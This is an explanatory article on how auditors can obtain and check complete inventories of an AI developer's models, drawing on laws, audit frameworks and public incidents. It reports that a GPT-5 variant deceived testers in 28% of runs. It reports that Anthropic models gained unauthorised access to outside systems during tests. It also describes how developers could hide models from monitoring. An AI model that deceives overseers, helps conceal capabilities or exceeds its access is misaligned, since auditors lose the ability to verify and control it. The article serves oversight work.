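# Auditing an AI developer's inventory of models and capabilities: how to reveal evidence in steps and check that the list is complete

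## What the audit asks for and who can require it

A capability inventory lists the AI models a developer has, released or not, and what each one can do and under what conditions. It becomes a declaration when the developer formally submits it to an auditor, dated and signed by a responsible person. The auditor then has to judge whether the entries are true and whether anything is missing.

Missing entries are the harder problem. A developer can truthfully answer every question about its released models without mentioning its strongest model, because no question asked about it. Most outside assessments would miss the omission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

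The auditor often has prior evidence, such as a former employee's mention of a project or a model's name in a document. Showing all of it at the start would let the developer list only what the auditor already knows about, but showing none of it would deny an honest developer the chance to correct a mistake. Incremental disclosure means revealing the evidence in steps and letting the developer answer or amend the list before each one. Psychologists have tested versions of it in interview experiments, and weapons inspectors have had to deal with incomplete declarations. Nobody appears to have published a protocol for using it on AI developers, so any account of how it would work there has to rely on other fields and on reasoning.

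### Models, checkpoints, variants and internal use

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and engineers save copies of them at intervals during the process. Each copy is called a checkpoint. A fine-tuned variant is a trained model that the developer has trained further on narrower material, for instance to suit one customer, make it better at programming, or remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company. Staff may use it to write software or run experiments while outside customers have no access to it.

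A full answer to "which models do you have?" is long. Brundage and colleagues list what a frontier developer (one whose systems are within about a year of the best available) typically keeps: multiple checkpoints, variants from later stages of training, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved of these and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Such an audit's finding about the flagship product is true, but it misleads readers if they take it to describe the whole company.

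A list of a developer's products can leave out important capabilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If an auditor had spent those weeks asking only about the Claude models then on sale, every answer could have been accurate and the auditor would still have misjudged what the company could do. This example is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the model from a real auditor. According to the paper, frontier companies normally deploy their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and iteration before a possible public release.

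### Correct is not the same as complete

A list is correct if its entries are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on it. Suppose a company declares twelve models. The auditor can ask for access to each one, test it, and compare the results with what the company wrote. If all twelve entries match, the list is correct, but the auditor still cannot tell whether the company has more models, because the tests covered only models on the list. Evidence of a thirteenth model has to come from another source, such as an employee, a document written for another purpose, or records of what the company's computers ran.

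One such find is enough to show that a list is incomplete. If the declaration includes every model the auditor already knew about, it may still be incomplete, because the company may have guessed which models those were and left out others. The easier they were to guess, the weaker the evidence that the list is complete, which is the main reason it matters what the auditor reveals and when.

A gap is any difference between the declaration and the evidence, whatever its cause. A strategic omission is a gap the company creates on purpose by leaving out an item, usually because it expects the auditor not to know about it. From outside, it can look identical to an accidental gap. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that cannot account for all the computing power it uses may have a poor grasp of its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

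A developer that agrees to answer an auditor's questions still has reasons to leave things out. Competitors could learn what is coming from a description of an unreleased model, a company may want few people to know about a model that is good at breaking into computers, and a longer list brings more questions. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential, and they propose controlling how auditors see the material, through on-site review, monitored devices and nondisclosure agreements. That seems right, and it means that confidentiality is a much better argument for guarding the inventory closely than for shortening it.

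Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting audits. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

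### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on their access, their time and what they must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. They also advocate such audits, and Brundage founded a nonprofit to promote them, though Kahn reports that it does not intend to conduct any itself.

| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
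|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints and variants, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of how the company allocated computing power; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
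| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, including their weights; detailed computing records; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independently selected audit teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

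Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to the costs, and both 2027 dates assume that significant investment begins soon.

For an inventory, the important difference between AALs is what the auditor must assume. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests of the system they are given, but they cannot detect undisclosed systems or training runs, or any intentional concealment.

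AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. For example, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks catch negligence and cherry-picked results. But auditors can sample only from systems they know about, so they will miss a model the company has kept hidden. They must also assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

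At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone shows otherwise. Auditors look for major undisclosed training runs through compute accounting, which means systematically tracking how the company used its computing power. An audit at this level should catch most concealment, but it still depends on trusting the monitoring and the honesty and competence of at least one auditor. A company could still hide a model if it had compromised the monitoring equipment or colluded with others.

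AAL-4 is meant to remove those last assumptions. Chips supply evidence of what they have run, and inspectors destroy a sample of them to look for tampering. Several audit teams work without shared dependencies, employees can claim bounties for reporting unaccounted-for computing power, and a separate team attacks the verification tools to test them. Brundage and colleagues therefore claim that AAL-4 alone can rule out materially significant deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure. They still make exceptions for entirely new evasion techniques and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography.

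These are design goals. Early pilots exist only for AAL-1, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time. They recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term aim for the most advanced companies. An inventory audit done now would therefore probably be at AAL-1 or AAL-2, where, according to the framework, a hidden model can escape notice. Prior evidence matters most at those levels because it does not depend on what the company chose to show.

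### What the law lets an auditor or regulator demand

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI expressly requires a developer to hand over a list of all its models. They cover only some models, mostly those about to be released to customers, and require less reporting on internal use.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the template for the American state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law from an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer therefore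 doesn't have to publish a report on a model it only uses internally, and the law doesn't cover models below the computing threshold, however capable they are.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The requirement covers assessments, and no provision requires the summary to name each model. Mythos Preview is known to have been used internally for at least six weeks, and a period of that length can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

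Maheshwari and colleagues, who wrote a common standard for internal-use reports under the Californian, New York and European rules, advise that such reports can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This is sensible for managing risk because it directs effort to where the danger is. But an inventory should help establish which model is the most capable, and this approach lets the developer decide that in advance. The regulator may then learn nothing about the other models.

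The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same threshold, definition of deployment and quarterly summaries. It also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The act lists the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts as contents of this statement, but not its models. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may also consider further reporting requirements. On a plain reading, officials could try to require a list of models, though a developer might object that this stretches a registration requirement. Officials would have no auditor to check the list, since legislators removed the bill's original requirement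 for third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to retain an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require the auditor to review them on site and may restrict note-taking or copying.

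The audit covers compliance with the act's own duties, which again include deployment reports and summaries on internal use but no inventory. An auditor would still have a fair argument for demanding one. Without a list of deployed models, it is hard to confirm that the developer reported on all of them, and it is hard to judge how the developer handles internal risk without knowing which models its staff use. The developer's lawyers could answer that a sample is enough, or that models below the threshold are outside the audit's scope, and they would probably be right about the scope. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement like New York's, due annually from 2027, and the state's emergency management agency can add to its required contents. All three states can impose civil penalties for false statements.

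In Europe, the detailed requirements are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter was drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Signatories must write a risk framework that takes account of the models they are developing and using as well as those they sell, and must give the European AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, including before release. These rules do more than the American laws to make companies track unreleased models, and an auditor could later ask for the resulting records. But the framework describes processes at a high level and need not list models.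 The full risk assessment is due before a model goes on the market at the latest, and the same deadline applies to the company's report on that model to the AI Office, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The European Commission's own powers under the AI Act back up the code, and the Commission has been able to use them since August 2, 2026. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of models that meet the act's test for systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of these models. The list is the closest thing to an official register, but the act defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the market, so the scheme is poorly suited to purely internal models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly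 when documents are not enough or when it is investigating systemic risk. Both articles refer to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which suggests that officials must know about a model before they can ask about it.

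## Defining what the developer must list

Since no law defines a complete model list, the auditor has to define one in the request. Suppose a company sells two models, Heron 3 and the smaller Heron 3 Mini. The auditor asks which AI models it has and what they can do. The company names those two and describes them accurately.

The company has five other systems. Its safety staff use a copy of Heron 3 that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Engineers paused training Heron 4 in August, and hundreds of staff write software with a coding tool that runs on one of its early checkpoints. A subsidiary has a chemistry model, and a partner runs a customised Heron 3 on its own machines. Whoever drafted the reply could sincerely regard the copy without refusals as test equipment, Heron 4 as unfinished, the coding tool as software, and the other two as somebody else's responsibility. The auditor therefore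 doesn't know about the company's most advanced model, even though nobody has lied.

Real developers also make distinctions of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind said it considered Gemini 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship model for the purposes of its safety framework, although it had since released Gemini 3.1 Pro. It added that it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The company stated both things openly, and both may be reasonable, but a request for "new flagship models" could have missed 3.1 Pro.

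### How honest lists come out incomplete

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and these lists show how much can be left out even when no one plans to hide anything. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the twenty gave comprehensive information for every use, and the other fifteen lists had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some lacked required details, such as whether a use was planned or already running. Some agencies entered stages that were not in the official guidance, such as "exploratory", and two listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

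GAO compared the agencies' entries with the requirements. This method finds faulty entries but would not reveal a use that an agency never reported. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its next inventory in response to the criticism, but GAO still found gaps.

The Small Business Administration failed to publish its AI inventories from 2021 through 2024 and published its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency had an internal inventory in 2024 but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. That year a senator asked why the agency had not reported uses of AI in fraud detection that it had publicly acknowledged.

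The rules can also create a gap. When GAO later studied generative AI at twelve agencies, it had inventories from only eleven, because the Department of Defense is exempt.

An AI company has stronger commercial reasons for secrecy than most of these agencies, but it also has unclear categories, poor records and staff who leave. A missing model is therefore weak evidence of deliberate omission unless the auditor's definition is tight enough to rule out many of the innocent explanations in advance.

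### What counts as one model

Bank supervisors have the most mature wording to borrow. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and they exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most software that only follows fixed rules. They say that bank inventories commonly include models under development as well as those in use. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor withholds the code.

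An AI auditor can follow this guidance in stating what is excluded and in starting before a model goes into use, but can't copy its text unchanged. The regulators left out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance is also unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

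For an AI developer, the natural unit to list is a set of weights, because two sets can behave differently under the same product name. Listing by product family would be much shorter, but it would put Heron 3 and the copy without refusals in the same entry. However, listing every set of weights would require an entry for every checkpoint, and one training run can leave hundreds. A workable rule is to require a separate entry for any checkpoint that staff have used for real work, tested for dangerous capabilities or shared outside the company, and for the latest checkpoint from any unfinished run. The developer can cover the rest in one line that gives their number, dates and storage location. Those remaining checkpoints could include a strong one that nobody has tested, so the auditor should be allowed to test a random sample of them.

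Variants without safeguards need their own entries. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety document the company published with the model in 2025, includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, acted deceptively in roughly 4% of test runs. The "helpful-only" version, which developers train to comply with requests instead of refusing, did so in 28%. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but one entry could not have described both versions. There are usually few such variants, so listing them takes little work. But the entries are sensitive because thieves would especially want these models' weights, so the auditor may have to read the entries on site.

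A large model's entry may not cover the capabilities of a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate it. OpenAI's results show that a smaller model can succeed where a larger one fails, though OpenAI may not have made its smaller model by distillation. In a set of simulated cyberattacks, with 30 attempts at each, gpt-5-thinking solved none without hints, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one of them twice. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini also became the first model to solve another. OpenAI judged that this still fell short of a significant cyber risk.

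A model can also do more when it has tools, such as a web browser or a command line. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system which uses such tools, beat gpt-5-thinking on two of the six tests of whether AI could help to improve AI. The tools may not explain the whole difference, since the two systems differ in other ways, but a list of models alone would have left out the best performer on those two tests. A developer can't list every combination of model and tools, because engineers change them constantly. The rules need only require an entry for each combination that staff use routinely or that produced the best result on a listed test.

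### Size, dates and ownership

The request also needs a lower limit so that the company doesn't have to list models such as its spam filters. If the limit is based on computing power, like California's, the developer can apply it without testing anything, and the auditor can check the result against computing records. But this limit misses small, specialised models, such as the subsidiary's chemistry model. A limit based on capability is closer to what the auditor cares about, but a developer could keep a model off the list by never testing it.

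The Federal Reserve and other regulators avoid a similar problem by matching the scrutiny to the model's importance. Under their guidance, important models get a rigorous review, while a bank may only need to identify a model it considers immaterial and watch for changes that could make it matter. An AI auditor could likewise require a full entry for any model above either limit and one line for any other model above a low minimum. A fine-tuned or distilled model should get a full entry if its parent does, because it can inherit much of the parent's ability with a small fraction of the computing power.

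The list needs to show what the company had at a specific time, such as midnight on September 30, 2026. Otherwise the company can claim that any missing model came later. But the company could schedule a training run around a single known date, so the request should also cover unfinished runs and everything the company had in the previous twelve months. The company should also have to report additions until the audit ends. A longer period covers more, but the records get worse the further back it goes.

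Paused models belong on the list because their weights still exist and work can resume at any time. Deleted models belong there too, even though there is nothing left to test, because otherwise a developer could easily shorten the list by deleting models. Including them also protects an honest company. A former employee may tell the auditor about a deleted model, and an entry for it would show that the company didn't hide it. The entry needs only a few facts, such as the model's dates, its best known result, who ordered the deletion and whether copies remain. The federal inventories are a precedent. MeriTalk reports that agencies must list decommissioned systems as well as those in development or in use.

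Ownership is the most complicated choice. A company could take a project off its list by moving it to a subsidiary, so the request should cover every organisation that the company controls. It should also cover models that a partner runs, if the company trained them or the models they were built from. Listing these models takes more work, because contracts may restrict what the company can reveal, and it may not know what the partner has changed. If it doesn't know, it can answer "unknown", provided that the entry names the partner. Other developers' public models can stay off the list even if staff use them, because they reveal little about what the company has built.

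Under these rules the Heron company would declare seven systems instead of two, plus a few lines for unused checkpoints.

### A specimen entry

The entry below is invented. It describes the company's coding tool.

| Field | Specimen answer | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | H4-C3 with Workbench; staff call it "Sparrow"; digital fingerprint of the weights file | Evidence often mentions a nickname, and the fingerprint shows whether two files are the same |
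| Parent model | Third saved checkpoint of Heron 4, fine-tuned on computer code | Reveals the unfinished Heron 4 |
| Status on September 30, 2026 | In use; training of the parent paused on August 14 | Fixes the date of the answer |
| Training dates and compute | June 2 to July 20, 2026; 1.4 × 10^26 operations for the parent to that point, 3 × 10^23 for fine-tuning | Allows comparison with computing records |
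| Who uses it | About 300 engineers since August 1; no outside access; can edit code and start training runs | Shows how far the company relies on it |
| Tests run | Programming tasks; 12 simulated cyberattacks, 30 attempts at each | Gives the basis for the stated capabilities |
| Tests not run | Biology and deception, both planned for the finished model | Separates "cannot do it" from "nobody checked" |
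| Best result | Solved 5 of the 12 cyberattacks at least once, without hints | An average could hide rare successes |
| Elicitation used | Command line and web search; longest reasoning setting; no extra fine-tuning; three weeks of one engineer's time | Shows how hard the company tried |

The number of attempts can change whether testers find a capability. When OpenAI first tested ChatGPT agent on one simulated cyberattack, the model failed all 16 attempts. In a later round, it succeeded once in 30. If its true success rate was one in 30, it would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the earlier result was weak evidence that it could not do the task. OpenAI also warns that the setting for answer length can affect results. It ran its safety tests with GPT-5 set to give its longest answers, but used the medium setting for a programming score in its launch announcement.

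The developer should leave no field blank. An empty box could mean that the developer didn't run the test, lost the record or preferred not to answer, so the form should offer "not tested", "unknown" and "withheld" as separate answers. The form should also define each status, to prevent the improvised categories that GAO found.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) usefully distinguishes two levels of model use in its 2026 survey: "broad deployment", where many teams have access for normal use, and "development access", where only specific teams are testing or building the model. Five of the nine companies FLI graded returned the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They could skip any question, and FLI asked them not to include confidential information because it planned to publish the answers.

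Only three of the 34 questions concerned internal deployment, and none covered which models the company was using. OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Z.ai reported a formal process with lighter requirements than for public release. Anthropic said in general terms that its safeguards vary with the product, the type of harm and the use. When grading internal monitoring, FLI relies on published frameworks for Google DeepMind and Meta and cites no survey answers from either. One company said that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment, while another said they finished before it. Voluntary surveys can therefore produce useful information about practices, but they provide much less than an inventory would.

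### Statements that something does not exist

A list commits the developer only to what is on it. To cover anything left off, the auditor can ask for a negative statement, such as "we have no model more capable than this one". If the developer has left out a stronger model, it must then admit the omission, refuse to answer or make a false statement.

"More capable" has no clear meaning when gpt-5-thinking-mini can do better than the larger version at cyberattacks and worse at other tasks. It is better to ask about one ability at a time: on September 30, did the company have any model, finished or not, that scored higher on this test, or any untested model that its researchers expected to score higher? Including researchers' expectations prevents the company from answering no just because it hadn't tested a model.

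The Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025), from an earlier survey, contains a real example of a company stating what it doesn't have: "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability". The company cites its Preparedness Framework, the name of OpenAI's safety policy. "Currently" means little without a date, because new training can make the statement outdated within months. The company sets the Critical threshold itself, and it's unclear whether "possess" covers a model still in training.

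METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, has used such statements in practice. For its 2025 evaluation of gpt-5-thinking, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions depended on. OpenAI's published summary includes assertions that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results and no internal tools or elicitation techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR could not have established these things by testing the model alone. It wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August that the answers had increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

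However, the public can't check the exact promises. Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's wording from its published report, and that no redaction affected the report's conclusions. The assertions in OpenAI's summary also concern only one model and don't rule out that others exist.

METR has since moved towards assessing whole companies. It announced the plan in its *Progress Report* for November (2025). By its *Progress Report* for March to June (2026), it had examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its evidence included statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. These assessments are much closer to an inventory audit than tests of a single model before release, but they still depend on knowing which models are the most capable.

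When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had developed for the company assessments. OpenAI also gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's information mattered because METR did not consider its own measurements of the model's abilities robust and relied partly on test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

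### The catch-all closing question

Even careful definitions may not cover everything the developer has. The auditor can therefore add a catch-all question about whether the developer has left out any model, system or test result that the auditor would probably want to know about. The developer then can't claim that nobody asked, but its answer is less useful if it has already seen the auditor's evidence.

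The question is too vague on its own, because a lawyer can honestly answer "no" after taking a narrow view of what the auditor would want. It helps to include examples, such as projects under another name, models that staff argued about including, and results that surprised the people who ran the test. The developer should also be able to answer "yes, but we can't discuss it". A developer with a confidential government project could then be truthful without revealing the details, and the auditor would know that the list has a gap.

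### The signed representation

Financial auditors face the same problem of unrecorded items. Near the end of an audit, they ask senior managers to sign a letter, known as a management representation, confirming that they have provided all relevant information and access and that the company's records include all its transactions. Under ISA 580, the international standard on these letters, the letter is necessary evidence but not sufficient on its own. If managers refuse to confirm these points, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

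An AI developer could sign a similar letter, which might read, "After asking the heads of research, computing and each subsidiary, we confirm that the attached list includes every model that meets the definition on September 30, 2026." Naming the people consulted matters because a chief executive who has asked nobody can truthfully sign a letter that begins "to the best of my knowledge". The heads of research and computing should sign too, since they are more likely to know about an obscure project. Asking around will probably turn up some forgotten models, and signing makes the signers responsible for any false statement.

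The signature is weak evidence, though, because dishonest managers can sign as easily as honest ones. As an invented example, suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a model, and expects 95% of honest companies and 90% of dishonest ones to sign. A signature would lower the 20% only to about 19%, while a refusal would raise it to about 33%.

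## Gathering and grading evidence before the request

The auditor needs independent evidence to compare with the signed list. Much of this is public, since developers mention unreleased models in safety documents, incident reports and research announcements. The rest comes from estimates of computing power, records the developer prepared for others, and people who have worked there. The auditor should collect this evidence before sending the request, because the developer's answers will influence where the auditor looks afterwards.

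### Safety documents and incident reports

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It is strong evidence that the model existed by the publication date, and it may mention other versions that the developer tested, but it can contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The next day, the company corrected two mistyped model names and removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. An auditor using the first version could have searched for a model that didn't exist, so it is worth saving each version with its date.

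Incident reports can reveal models that a developer had no plans to announce. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Two were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The third was an internal research model "not intended for general release", according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An auditor could record that this model existed by July and had some hacking ability, but could not infer its size or other skills.

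Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards. This may mean that there are separate variants to list, or that testers switched off a filter outside the model, in which case there would be no extra set of weights.

Even a careful incident report can be incomplete. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and that the earliest incidents it found dated from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its search had missed, including one of a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company reported this itself, so the omission seems honest. The auditor can therefore use an incident report as evidence of the models it mentions, but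 not as evidence that no others were involved.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave more details about an unreleased, internal general-purpose model designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model had also found a technique that significantly improved results on a public benchmark for training a small language model. OpenAI gave staff limited access to the model, then paused that access and later restored it.

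An auditor could conclude that the model existed by May, that staff had used it, and that it could do some mathematical and AI research. OpenAI did not give the model's name, size or parent model, so the auditor would still have trouble matching it to an entry in a declaration.

### Research results from unnamed models

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which it credited to an "internal frontier model" in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The release is strong evidence that OpenAI has an unreleased model with great mathematical ability, but it's much harder to say how great that ability is.

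OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts contain only results the company considered significant enough to publish. An auditor can't get a success rate by dividing the 372 groups of results by 4,000, because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results.

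Some published results were also wrong. Mathematicians found a significant error that led to the withdrawal of three papers within two days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the proofs without a Lean check.

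It is also uncertain how much elicitation OpenAI used. OpenAI said that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. But it did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advised treating the single-agent claim as unverified until other people could use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. That result is evidence of what the whole system could do, but one copy of the model might do far less.

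Outsiders may still dispute a result after experts have checked it. On October 26, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had made progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns equations used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five external physicists said on November 10 they were satisfied that the model had solved the first part. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, rejects the claim that this result is half of the prize problem. The auditor should lower the grade for the stated capability because of this dispute, but the dispute hardly affects the evidence that the model exists.

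A developer may also fail to notice what its model has done. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers read a long OpenAI preprint and found a possible solution, which OpenAI had not announced, to a problem from the early 1970s. One of them said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its significance. Nobody has confirmed the proof, but if it is right, a company could omit a capability from its declaration because its staff didn't know about it.

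These announcements also leave the number of models unclear. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) credited "an internal model" with the company's attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI then credited unreleased models with the Erdős result in May, the Navier–Stokes result in September, the manuscripts in early October and the Yang–Mills result later that month. Infobae reports that the same model produced the manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes result. The five announcements could therefore concern four models, or several checkpoints of one.

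Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that a recent "step change in performance of our internal model" came before the Navier–Stokes work began (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). The change might have come from a new model or a better checkpoint of an old one. OpenAI also said that it used GPT-6 Astra to convert the proof into Lean, which suggests that the internal model was not the version of Astra it was then releasing.

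A product name makes it easier to match evidence to the developer's declaration. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An auditor can look for GPT-6.1 Astra in the declaration even though customers never received it. If OpenAI had said nothing about a version 6.1, the missing number would have been weak evidence of an unreleased model, because companies sometimes skip numbers.

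### Data centres, chips and cloud contracts

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can estimate their capacity from satellite images, building permits and electricity connections. Suppose the Heron company's main site has 100 megawatts of power. If each AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site can run about 70,000 chips. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40% of that, the site could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26.

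This is an upper limit on what the company could have trained there, and doesn't show what it did train. The company may have used the chips that summer to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments. The auditor may also have guessed the wrong type of chip, which could make the estimate several times too high or too low.

Chip purchases and cloud contracts have similar limits. A large order shows that the company expected to need computing power, but the chips may arrive months later or go to a partner. The headline value of a cloud contract may cover several years of spending, some of it optional. The company can also rent computers through a subsidiary, so a small contract in its own name doesn't prove that it had little capacity. This evidence is most useful for a first estimate of how large an undeclared model could be, which the auditor can later refine through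 compute accounting.

### Earlier declarations and internal audits

The company may already have described its models to a regulator, an investor or another auditor. If a model appears in an earlier document but not in a later one, the company should be able to explain whether it deleted, renamed or merged the model. But the earlier document may have used a narrower definition of a model. In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic focused on Mythos Preview, its latest and most capable model, so it would prove little if other models were missing from that analysis. Anthropic redacted part of the public report and said it would show the redacted text to some external reviewers. An auditor with the same access could learn more, but would need permission to use the text for another purpose.

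These documents also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and software.

Internal auditors are staff or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of information these auditors could use: structural, such as organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as staff interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. Any of these could mention an unlisted model. For example, an incident record might give the model's nickname, and an access log might show how many people used it.

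However, internal auditors choose what to examine based on risk, so they may never have looked at a small research model. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covers company-wide controls, so there may be few findings to read. Findings that the company supplied are a weak test of its declaration, because the company knows the auditor has them.

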